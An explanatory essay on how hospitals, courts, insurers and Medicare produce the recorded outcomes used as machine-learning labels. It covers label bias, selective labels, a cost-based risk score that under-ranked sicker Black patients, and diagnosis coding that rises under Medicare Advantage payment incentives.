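# How institutions produce the outcome labels that AI systems learn from

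## From an event to a record

In machine learning, a label is the value a model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether a defendant is arrested again, or what performance rating a job applicant would receive. Developers rarely establish these values themselves. They take them from files that a hospital, insurer, police force, court or employer keeps for its own purposes. The *actual outcome* is the state or event one wants to know about, such as having diabetes or having committed a burglary. The *recorded outcome* is what an institution wrote down about it, such as a diagnosis code or a conviction. Labels in medicine, law and hiring are nearly always recorded outcomes, but the doctors, judges and managers who use the models mostly want to know about actual ones. How much the two differ depends on whom the institution examined, what its staff concluded, and what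 they stood to gain or lose by recording it.

Models most often learn from labels through supervised learning. A developer assembles past cases, each with a set of features (age, earlier diagnoses, test results) and a label. The model makes a prediction for each case, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) write the goal as minimising the expected value of J(prediction, y), where y is the label and J is the loss. That expression does not include the patient's actual state. A language model can also learn from labels by reward. It writes an answer, a program counts the answer as correct if it matches the recorded outcome, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

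### One illness on its way into the file

Type 2 diabetes can go on for years with few symptoms. Suppose a woman of fifty has it. No record changes on the day her disease begins, and several people have to act before a model can learn from her case.

She has to seek care, which may bring her treatment but means losing a morning's pay, perhaps paying a fee, and risking bad news. Distance matters too. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites dozens of studies of cancer patients in which those who live far from a treatment centre are screened less often.

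Then a doctor has to order a blood test. Ordering it takes up part of a short appointment and spends the payer's money, but not ordering it exposes the doctor to a complaint or a lawsuit if the disease is found later. Payers can influence this choice. Agniel and colleagues cite a study of at least 100 clinical practices in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, presumably without making more people depressed.

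When the result comes back, the doctor has to decide what it means. This is easy if the reading is very high. If it is close to the cut-off, the doctor may repeat the test, advise a change of diet and record nothing, or make the diagnosis. A diagnosis gives the patient access to drugs and equipment and commits the clinic to years of follow-up.

The doctor or a professional coder then turns the note into a diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which is used for payment, statistics and research. The coder's employer wants the insurer to accept the claim, and an auditor may later demand money back for a code that the notes do not support. In *When data drive health*, Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how the data that clinics keep often depend on outside information requirements, particularly those of health insurers.

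The insurer then pays or refuses. Refusing saves it money and may lead to a dispute, and the clinic may revise the code and resubmit the claim. The final record has one code and one date. The date, as Agniel and colleagues observe, is when the doctor made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began, and reimbursement policy may influence a visit's billing code more than the patient's reason for coming did.

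Her diabetes can drop out of the record at any of these points. A disease she does not have can also get into the record through a misread result, a coding error, or a code that somebody chose because it brings in money.

### The arithmetic of a recorded rate

Three quantities connect the record with the truth. Call p the actual rate, the share of a group that has the condition. The recording rate, s, is the share of people with the condition whose record shows it. The false-record rate, f, is the share of people without the condition whose record shows it all the same. The chance that a random member of the group has the condition on record is then:

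P(recorded) = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The recording rate, s, is the product of the rates at each of the steps above. If 95% of diabetics see a doctor, 80% of those get a test, 95% of those tested get a diagnosis and 95% of those diagnosed get a code, then s is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 69%, even though no single step loses more than 20% of the people who reach it.

In each of three hypothetical groups, exactly 20% of people are ill. The groups differ only in how thoroughly and carefully institutions examine and record them.

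| Group | Recording rate s | False-record rate f | Recorded rate | Ill but not on record, per 1,000 | On record but not ill, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 18% | 20 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 12% | 80 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 5% | 22% | 20 | 40 |

A model trained on these records that knows only which group a person belongs to will predict risks of 18%, 12% and 22% for the three groups. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated to the records. For example, 12% of the people given a 12% risk have the condition on file. A developer who tests the model on held-out records will therefore find nothing wrong, yet the predictions are wrong for all three groups. If a health service offered check-ups in order of predicted risk, group C would come first and group B last, even though group B has four times as many unrecorded patients as either of the other groups.

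Even a correct total can hide wrong records. If f in group C fell to 2.5%, the recorded rate would be exactly 20%, the true figure, but 20 sick people per 1,000 would be missing from the record and 20 healthy people would be in it. How much a few wrong records matter depends on the question. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared the results of a simple records search with a trustworthy reference standard for a set of pneumonia cases. The search came fairly close, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the mortality figure substantially.

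Anyone who knows s and f can calculate the actual rate, p = (P(recorded) − f) / (s − f), but the record contains neither. If f is 0, a recorded rate of 12% fits an actual rate of 20% when s is 60%, or about 13% when s is 90%. If f is 5% and s is 90%, it fits an actual rate of about 8%. To find out which is correct, somebody has to examine people as well as the record.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix flawed labels. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and the detector improves when she adds photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He adds many more women to his data but sees no change, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings come from the same source as the old.

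### Random error, systematic error and selective labels

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Y*, the outcome that a decision-maker cares about, from Y, the proxy in the data, such as rearrest in place of reoffending or the cost of care in place of medical need. Its causal diagram links both to a person's features, to circumstances that only the human decision-maker sees, and to the decision itself. A developer who uses a recorded outcome as a label also adopts a theory of how Y measures Y*, usually without stating it. In much of the work the paper reviews, the theory is that Y equals Y*.

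Guerdan and colleagues borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, such as whether the same case would get the same label on another day or from another clerk. Validity concerns systematic error, which shifts labels in one direction for everyone or for some people. They liken reliability to statistical variance and validity to statistical bias.

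Random error generally does less damage, though it does not cancel out in a yes-or-no label. Suppose a careless clerk enters the wrong answer for one person in ten, whoever the person is. A group with 20% ill then has a recorded rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. This is f + (s − f)·p with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The recorded rate is wrong, but it rises with p as long as s is larger than f, so people at higher actual risk still get higher predictions. If s or f differs between groups, the ranking can also be wrong, as it is for groups A, B and C. A systematic difference of this kind is called label bias.

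Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured the effect of label bias by introducing it deliberately. In well-known datasets on income, credit, crime, employment and medical images, they changed a share of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, which amounts to lowering s for that group alone. In other runs they left the labels alone and removed some or all of the group's members from the training data. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Label bias was a more serious cause of unequal treatment than underrepresentation, which is commonly seen as the main danger. However, they treated the original labels as the truth, and at least one of them, recidivism, also comes from institutional records.

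Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines which outcomes an institution learns. A court can observe rearrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released. A hospital has a test result only for patients whom a doctor sent for the test. In bail data, the outcome is blank for detained defendants, so an analyst can see that it is missing. Medical datasets often record a zero for untested patients instead. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write y for the true state (1 if ill), t for testing (1 if the patient had the test), and y·t for the label. A sick patient without a test gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a healthy person.

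With a perfectly accurate test, f is then zero and s is the share of sick people who get the test. Groups A and B could be equally sick, with doctors testing 90% of A and 60% of B. A model trained on such labels will underestimate illness in the undertested group, and Chang and Wiens warn that it may then recommend fewer tests for that group. Training only on patients who had the test avoids the false zeros, but it discards much of the data, and the result may not apply to everyone else because doctors do not choose whom to test at random. Guerdan and colleagues note that the usual statistical corrections cannot fully fix this problem if doctors based their choice on something they saw but did not record, and that is also related to the outcome.

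A decision can also change the outcome itself, and then even a flawless record misleads. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a case from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels were deaths, and there was no reason to think anyone had miscounted them, so in the formula s was 100% and f was zero. One model learned that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said this was likely because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used this model to decide admissions would have given asthmatics the lowest priority. The doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone got the same care, but the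 labels recorded deaths under the care each patient actually got.

Guerdan and colleagues conclude that building a predictive model takes two steps, measurement (choosing a proxy for Y*) and prediction (learning to forecast that proxy), and that a test on held-out records checks only the prediction. Their suggestions for checking the measurement include testing whether a model trained on one proxy also forecasts other plausible proxies, and calculating how much label error would overturn a conclusion. Comparing proxies is a weaker check when both come from the same institution and miss the same things. They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted the recorded outcome perfectly. Their framework leaves out generative models and reinforcement learning, although rewarding a model for matching Y raises the same question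 of how well Y represents Y*.

### An older argument about official statistics

Sociologists argued about this more than sixty years ago, over juvenile delinquency. Robert Merton had complained that successive layers of error separate the real rate of deviant behaviour from the official one. In *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales*, the Spanish translation of an article from *Social Problems*, Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) distinguished young people's conduct from the work of the police, probation officers and courts who define, classify and record some of them as delinquents. They argued that this work, which they called "deviant-processing activities", produces the official rates, and that researchers should instead read the rates as measures of how the organisations operate.

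They offered a small piece of evidence in a footnote. Cicourel was studying two communities in southern California with about 100,000 inhabitants each. The one with the slightly larger population and the higher rate of adult crime had 3,200 confirmed or suspected juvenile cases and two juvenile officers. The other had about 8,000 cases and five officers. Both had about 1,600 cases per officer. Officers may generate cases, or a town with more trouble may hire more officers, and two communities are too few to tell which.

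Under Kitsuse and Cicourel's definition, a youth whom no agency has processed is not officially deviant, so his absence from the statistics is not an error. This suited their purpose because they wanted to explain the rates, and the records were what they were studying. People who use predictive models can't adopt the same definition. A clinic, for example, wants to find everyone who has diabetes, including patients whose records lack a diagnosis code.

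They credited the idea of rate-producing activity to Harold Garfinkel, who had studied how people became patients at a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* has a chapter on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records. The clinic's folders lacked much of the information a researcher would need to count and compare patients, but the staff had sound reasons for leaving it out. Filling in forms took time away from patients. Staff also wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic and could supply what was missing, and they wanted to be able to show later, if anyone asked, that they had dealt with the patient properly. Stricter supervision of the paperwork would not have removed those reasons.

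Archivists long held that records are impartial because they arise as a by-product of action and nobody makes them for posterity. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, describes this traditional premise and notes that it had come under sustained criticism. Developers who regard hospital data as neutral because nobody collected it for their purpose rely on much the same premise.

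### Test orders against test results

Laboratory data let researchers quantify Garfinkel's theme because they contain both a measurement of the patient's body and a trace of what the doctor did. Agniel and colleagues used the records of 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006. They first ignored the test results and asked, for each of 272 common tests, whether the existence of an order was associated with a patient's chance of being alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It was for 233 of the tests (86%). An order was associated with higher odds of death for 211 tests and lower odds for 22, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

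They then compared how well survival could be predicted from a test's result and from the circumstances of the order: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test. For 174 tests, either kind of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race. For 118 of these (68%), the circumstances predicted survival better than the result did.

White blood cell counts help show why. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test reflects their judgement of the patient, which may not be recorded elsewhere in the file. The gap was wider still for repeat tests. Three-year survival was 78.9% for patients with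 a normal count less than a day after their previous test, compared with 97.4% (low) and 95.3% (high) for patients with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs.

The 68% depends heavily on repeat testing. It comes from models that included two consecutive tests, in which the interval between them was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 tests, compared with 56 for the value of the result. In models with only one test, the value was the best predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple, so the figures compare two kinds of information and do not justify ignoring test results. Some tests follow a daily rhythm in the body, which may partly explain why the hour is predictive.

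Orders were inputs to the model here, whereas in the formula they help determine the label. The two uses are linked because a doctor's suspicion determines who gets a test, and so who can get a diagnosis. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in the volume of data. They studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, using a standard scale of physical health on which higher classes mean sicker patients, and found that those in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1. The recording rate is therefore likely to be higher for people who look ill to a doctor than for people whose illness does not show. It will also vary between hospitals, and Agniel and colleagues accept that an accurate survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals the data came from.

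Even survival was a recorded outcome in their study. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients' details against a file that the US Social Security Administration keeps, so a missing or incorrect detail could leave a dead patient recorded as alive.

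## Health spending used as a measure of illness

An insurer knows what it paid for a patient's care last year and can check the amount without examining the patient. But even an accurate record of spending can be the wrong thing to predict, because the amount depends on how much care the patient got as well as how ill she was. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that predicted this spending. American health systems used the score to decide which patients should get extra help.

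### The programme and its score

The extra help came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so they are scarce. Ideally they would go to the patients who would gain most, but identifying those patients would mean estimating how each one would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients will gain most, so they only have to predict need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

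The study followed primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were covered by risk-based contracts, which typically make a provider bear part of the loss if its patients cost more than expected. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years respectively. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

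The algorithm used a year of insurance claims for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information from the patients' files and considered whether the programme would help.

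### Equal costs, unequal health

The researchers asked whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. The answer depends on the choice of outcome.

The score showed little or no racial bias when judged by patients' costs in the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

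The score did badly when judged against health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to get the same offer of help. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing relatively healthy White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

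The health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a simplified example, suppose insurers spend $2,000 per condition on White patients and $1,600 per condition on Black patients. A perfect cost model will then give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Improving the model's accuracy will not close this gap in illness, because the model already predicts spending perfectly.

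The Black patients in the sample had 58% more active conditions than the White patients (an average of 1.90 versus 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 versus $7,540 a year). An administrator who compared only average spending might miss the difference in illness and conclude that the hospital was doing more for its Black patients.

### How a medical bill comes about

A patient's yearly cost is the number of services she receives multiplied by their prices, and illness is only one influence on either.

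A patient first has to reach a doctor. Even with insurance, she may struggle to pay for transport, find child care or leave work. These obstacles fall more heavily on poor patients and, to the extent that race and poverty go together in the United States, on Black patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). They made nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19).

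Spending then depends on the doctor's decisions. Black patients generated less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency care and dialysis. A referral to a specialist can lead to scans, procedures and follow-up appointments, all of which enter next year's total. If the doctor does not make the referral, the patient costs less, and a model that predicts cost rates the patient as healthier.

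The patient also has to accept what the doctor recommends. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the provider was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to long-standing distrust of the health system, which some research traces partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

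Prices vary too. Two patients with identical treatment will have different totals if one patient's insurer has negotiated a lower fee for the same scan. The $1,801 gap combines all these influences, and the study does not estimate how much each one contributes. Part of the gap does reflect which illnesses people had, since it fell to $1,144 when the researchers held constant the specific conditions as well as their number.

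Leaving race out of the model did not prevent racial bias. A patient's past visits, procedures and costs already reflect her access to care, and a model trained to predict cost will use them. Postcode and travel distance would also reflect access, and adding either might make the cost forecast more accurate while lowering the scores of people who live far from a hospital.

### The case for predicting cost

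Cost has advantages as a label. Insurance claims contain it for every insured patient, in a single unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. The buyers of these scores also need to forecast next year's bills, whether they are insurers or hospitals that bear the risk of a budget overrun. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programme exists partly to reduce spending and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings.

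The algorithm's stated goal was to identify complex health needs, and the hospital used it to allocate nurses and appointments on that basis. This weakens the defence that the score did what its buyers wanted and that unequal access to care is a problem for someone else to solve. The financial argument is also weaker than it looks, because evidence suggests that care management does not lower costs overall. It works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. It may save little on a patient whose high costs come from a planned operation, because the patient will still need the operation. A payer who wanted to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

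*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021), where A is cost and B is need, argues more broadly that models trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a companion guide for health organisations, explains why by contrasting the cost score with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and performs poorly in Black patients. The oximeter is designed to measure the right quantity, so comparing its readings with true blood oxygen exposes the error. The cost score predicts cost accurately, so no routine accuracy check will show that cost is the wrong target. Detecting that problem requires specifying what the score is for and then measuring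 that.

Mullainathan (2021), in slides for the talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, called the label only the proximate cause. He suggested that the deeper cause was that people in health care often use "utilization" and "health" as synonyms. If so, people at the manufacturer and the hospital may not have noticed that they were choosing between money and illness, let alone decided that money mattered more.

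Emergency departments make the same substitution. Nearly all in the United States sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance as well as with urgency. Obermeyer and colleagues report in the playbook that emergency doctors and nurses at one academic medical centre listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and analysts used diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes to identify those conditions in the records. The index detected them much better in White patients than in Black patients.

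### Training on a different label

If the label caused the bias, changing it should reduce the bias even when everything else stays the same. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on two thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. For each model, the researchers then took the patients in the remaining third of the data who scored at or above the 97th percentile and calculated their share of all costs and illness.

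| Label in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but its share of avoidable costs fell by only half a percentage point. Patients selected by the avoidable-cost model had more avoidable spending and more illness than those selected by the total-cost model. These results weaken the financial case for using total cost, because a programme that saves money by keeping people out of hospital has little reason to prefer it.

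The 26.7% is much lower than the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, partly because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them. The lower figure is the better guide to what a hospital could achieve by retraining.

Doctors corrected the score a little at most, although they see the patients and the model uses only insurance claims. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3% of the patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If it had enrolled the same number from each percentile of the score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9%, and picking those with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2%. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all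 active chronic conditions, almost the same as under the random draw (3.4%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether she kept her insurance, and the simulations ignore these factors.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then developed a new version that kept the sample, predictors and training process but replaced future cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The paper ends with the collaboration still under way and improvements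 planned for a future version of the product, so the 84% comes from a test on existing data and doesn't measure how many more Black patients got a nurse.

A simpler repair would keep the cost model and convert its scores into expected illness. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, tried this on the synthetic dataset that the 2019 study released in place of its confidential records. They sorted patient-years into sets with similar predictors of illness and compared predicted with recorded illness in each set. They detected no average error across the whole dataset, but the converted score predicted too little illness in the sickest sets, which held the patients the programme is meant to reach, and too much in the others. The sickest sets made up about a third of the patient-years. Black patients were over-represented in them, and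 the score's error within them differed between Black and White patients. Because synthetic records only imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, the exact sizes of these errors matter less than their pattern.

Another possible repair, not needed in the retraining experiment, is to keep the label and impose a mathematical fairness rule on the model. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular rules of this sort often make marginalised groups worse off and can make every group worse off.

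### Checking the diagnoses against laboratory values

The new label counts chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, which are also institutional records, and the barriers that reduce spending can also reduce diagnoses. If more illness goes undiagnosed among Black patients than among White patients, the true difference at the 97th percentile is larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on the count will still rank some Black patients too low. If Black patients' more frequent emergency visits lead to more complete coding, the true difference could be smaller. The count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure.

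Laboratory values and vital signs are less subject to billing incentives than diagnosis codes, and they show more about severity. HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A billing department may have reasons to prefer one diagnosis code to another, but it does not determine the level of either substance. Laboratory values can also distinguish two patients who share a code for diabetes when only one has the disease under control.

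At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply a 7.6% difference in mortality for blood pressure and a 30% difference for HbA1c. Black patients also had worse values for creatinine, LDL cholesterol and haematocrit, a measure of anaemia. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large distortion from the programme itself, which might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled.

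These measurements still cover only people who were measured. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this even for blood pressure, which clinics measure in much the same way for everyone who attends, and they recommend comparing a score with as many measures as possible. Selection could bias the results in either direction. If doctors order HbA1c tests for Black patients only when diabetes is already obvious, the average among those tested will overstate the group's illness. The average will understate it if the Black patients with the worst access to care are never tested. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap in blood pressure, blood sugar and anaemia alike, because doctors order these measurements for different reasons.

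Creatinine is a less reliable measure of illness. Laboratories usually convert it into an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and British equations long included a correction for Black ethnicity. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, notes that the correction could affect whether a patient qualified for specialist care or a transplant. The correction assumed that Black people have higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function, which many doctors now reject. The 2019 study avoided the correction by using creatinine itself, but if the assumption is even partly true, part of the creatinine gap does not reflect illness.

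How well a model appears to perform can also depend on the measure of need used to check it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before hospitals adopt them, treats HbA1c as a less circular measure of need than a diabetes diagnosis, though it warns that HbA1c and the model's inputs share some causes. In one of its comparisons, the correlation between the model's score and need was 0.370 with one measure of need and 0.724 with another, patients' ratings of their own general health. Those ratings were also among the model's inputs, which inflated the second correlation. A blood test would likewise be a poor independent check if the model had already used it as an input.

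### Cost as a label after 2019

The 2019 study that criticised this practice became well known, but *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that researchers still often measure health by medical spending or by how often people use services. *Rethinking Cost-Sharing Policies* (2025), a study of chronic disease in China, sorted patients by their average yearly hospital costs for other diagnoses. It classed patients who had used no inpatient care as mild cases, those with costs below 15,000 yuan (about $2,262) as moderate, and those with higher costs as severe. The patients lived more than 20 km from the county centre on average, some of them more than 90 km away, and those with money or travel problems were less likely to use outpatient care. The study acknowledges that hospital costs reflect preferences for care as well as health, but distance and poverty can also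 affect those costs. A very sick person who could not get to a hospital would have been classed as a mild case.

There is less public evidence about commercial scores because vendors seldom disclose how they build them. Even the staff who use a score may not know its label. The playbook describes a typical case in which the head of a population health team says that the score predicts "risk", and only the vendor's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's cost. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, proposes that regulators ask whether a score predicts its intended target accurately and equitably. They could test this from the score's outputs without inspecting the model or exposing trade secrets. They would still need a measure of health to compare the outputs with, and the one most insurers already have is a list of diagnosis codes.

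## Medicare diagnosis codes under two payment rules

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover that member's care. This amount rises with the number and severity of the diagnoses on the member's record, whereas a doctor in traditional Medicare generally earns the same for a visit whether she lists two diagnoses or six. Because similar patients are coded under different incentives, researchers can compare the two groups to estimate how much diagnosis codes depend on payment.

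### From diagnosis to payment

An insurer that received the same amount for everyone would lose money on members with heart failure and make money on members who never see a doctor. It could then profit by designing plans that put sick people off. The purpose of risk adjustment is to remove that motive by paying more for members who are likely to cost more. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, write the payment for person i as:

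S<sub>i</sub> = C · r<sub>i</sub>, where r<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> · Λ

C is a base amount, about $10,000 a year on average in 2014, and r is the person's risk score. The score combines x, a list of ones and zeros that records the person's age group, sex and medical conditions, with Λ, the weight of each item. The average score in traditional Medicare is 1.0, so the insurer receives 30% more for a member who scores 1.3 than for one who scores 1.0.

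The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the score. Doctors put ICD codes on their claims, and the insurer collects each member's codes over a year and sends them to CMS. CMS sorts the codes that affect payment into hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs. Chronic kidney disease has four HCCs, ranked by severity, and only the most severe one on a person's record counts. CMS then adds the weights for the person's HCCs to the weights for age, sex and a few other characteristics. CMS uses diagnoses from 2025 to determine payments for 2026.

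*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His plan received $6,726 based on his age and sex. A code for diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If he also had a code for vascular disease, the plan received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. Adding one of the 20 most common HCCs to a member's record raises the plan's payment by about $3,400 a year on average.

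CMS estimates the weights by regressing the later spending of people in traditional Medicare on their diagnoses, then applies those weights to people in private plans. Geruso and Layton point out that this assumes a person's recorded conditions would be the same whichever insurer she chose.

Traditional Medicare also creates coding incentives. Its payment for an inpatient hospital stay depends partly on the diagnosis, which matters for conditions such as sepsis, and some groups of doctors earn bonuses that take into account how ill their patients appear in their records. The comparison is therefore between a strong incentive and a weaker one, and neither set of diagnosis codes gives a true count of illness.

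### Separating coding from selection

If members of private plans have higher scores than other Medicare beneficiaries, they may be sicker, and comparing the two averages cannot rule this out. Geruso and Layton therefore looked at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether or not they were in a private plan.

Who moves from traditional Medicare to private plans affects each group's average score, but only a change in illness or coding can change the average across both groups. Suppose a county has 1,000 people in traditional Medicare with an average score of 1.0, and 100 of the healthier ones, with an average of 0.8, move to private plans. The traditional average rises to 1.02 and the private average is 0.8, but the county average is still 1.0. If private plans then record more diagnoses and so add 0.064 to each mover's score, the county average rises to 1.0064. It would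 rise by the same amount if the movers had been the sickest people in the county.

Geruso and Layton applied this to the years after 2006, when a change in the law made private plans grow quickly in some counties and slowly in others. When a county's private share rose by 10 percentage points, its average score rose by 0.64 percentage points. This implies that a member's score in the first year of a private plan was 6.4% higher than it would have been in traditional Medicare. By the second year, the difference was 8.7%.

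The method would fail if people in the fast-growing counties were also becoming ill faster. One check is timing, because scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so the effect of a move should appear with a delay. Another is size, because a real increase of 6.4% in a market's risk would be equivalent to 39% of its consumers becoming diabetic, which is not believable over a year or two. Geruso and Layton also followed individuals in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and left commercial insurance for Medicare. The gap in scores between those who chose private plans and those who chose traditional Medicare was stable before 65 and jumped once they had joined.

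Plans owned by healthcare providers had scores 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have produced, nearly three times the effect in plans without such ties. Doctors write the codes that insurers want, so an ordinary insurer has to persuade or pay doctors who work for someone else.

Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from extra check-ups that patients value to outright fraud. Their estimates show how much extra coding private plans do, but not how many of the extra diagnoses are wrong, so "coding intensity" is a better term for what they measure.

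### MedPAC's estimates for 2024 to 2026

MedPAC uses a simpler method. It assumes that people in the two parts of Medicare are equally ill on average if they have the same age, sex, institutional status (such as living in a nursing home) and entitlement to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. It attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding.

By this method, scores in private plans were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and MedPAC projects a difference of about 10% for 2026. The law requires CMS to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9% to offset the difference. A 5.9% cut would still leave the 2026 scores about 4% higher (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), and MedPAC expects this remaining difference to cost Medicare $22 billion that year. Removing the whole difference would take a cut of 9.3%.

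The 10% projection for 2026 could still change. A year earlier, MedPAC projected 16% for 2025, but it has since lowered that figure to 12%, mainly because newer data showed slower growth in coding and a larger effect from a change in the payment model. The 2026 projection also does not explicitly account for insurers adapting to the new model.

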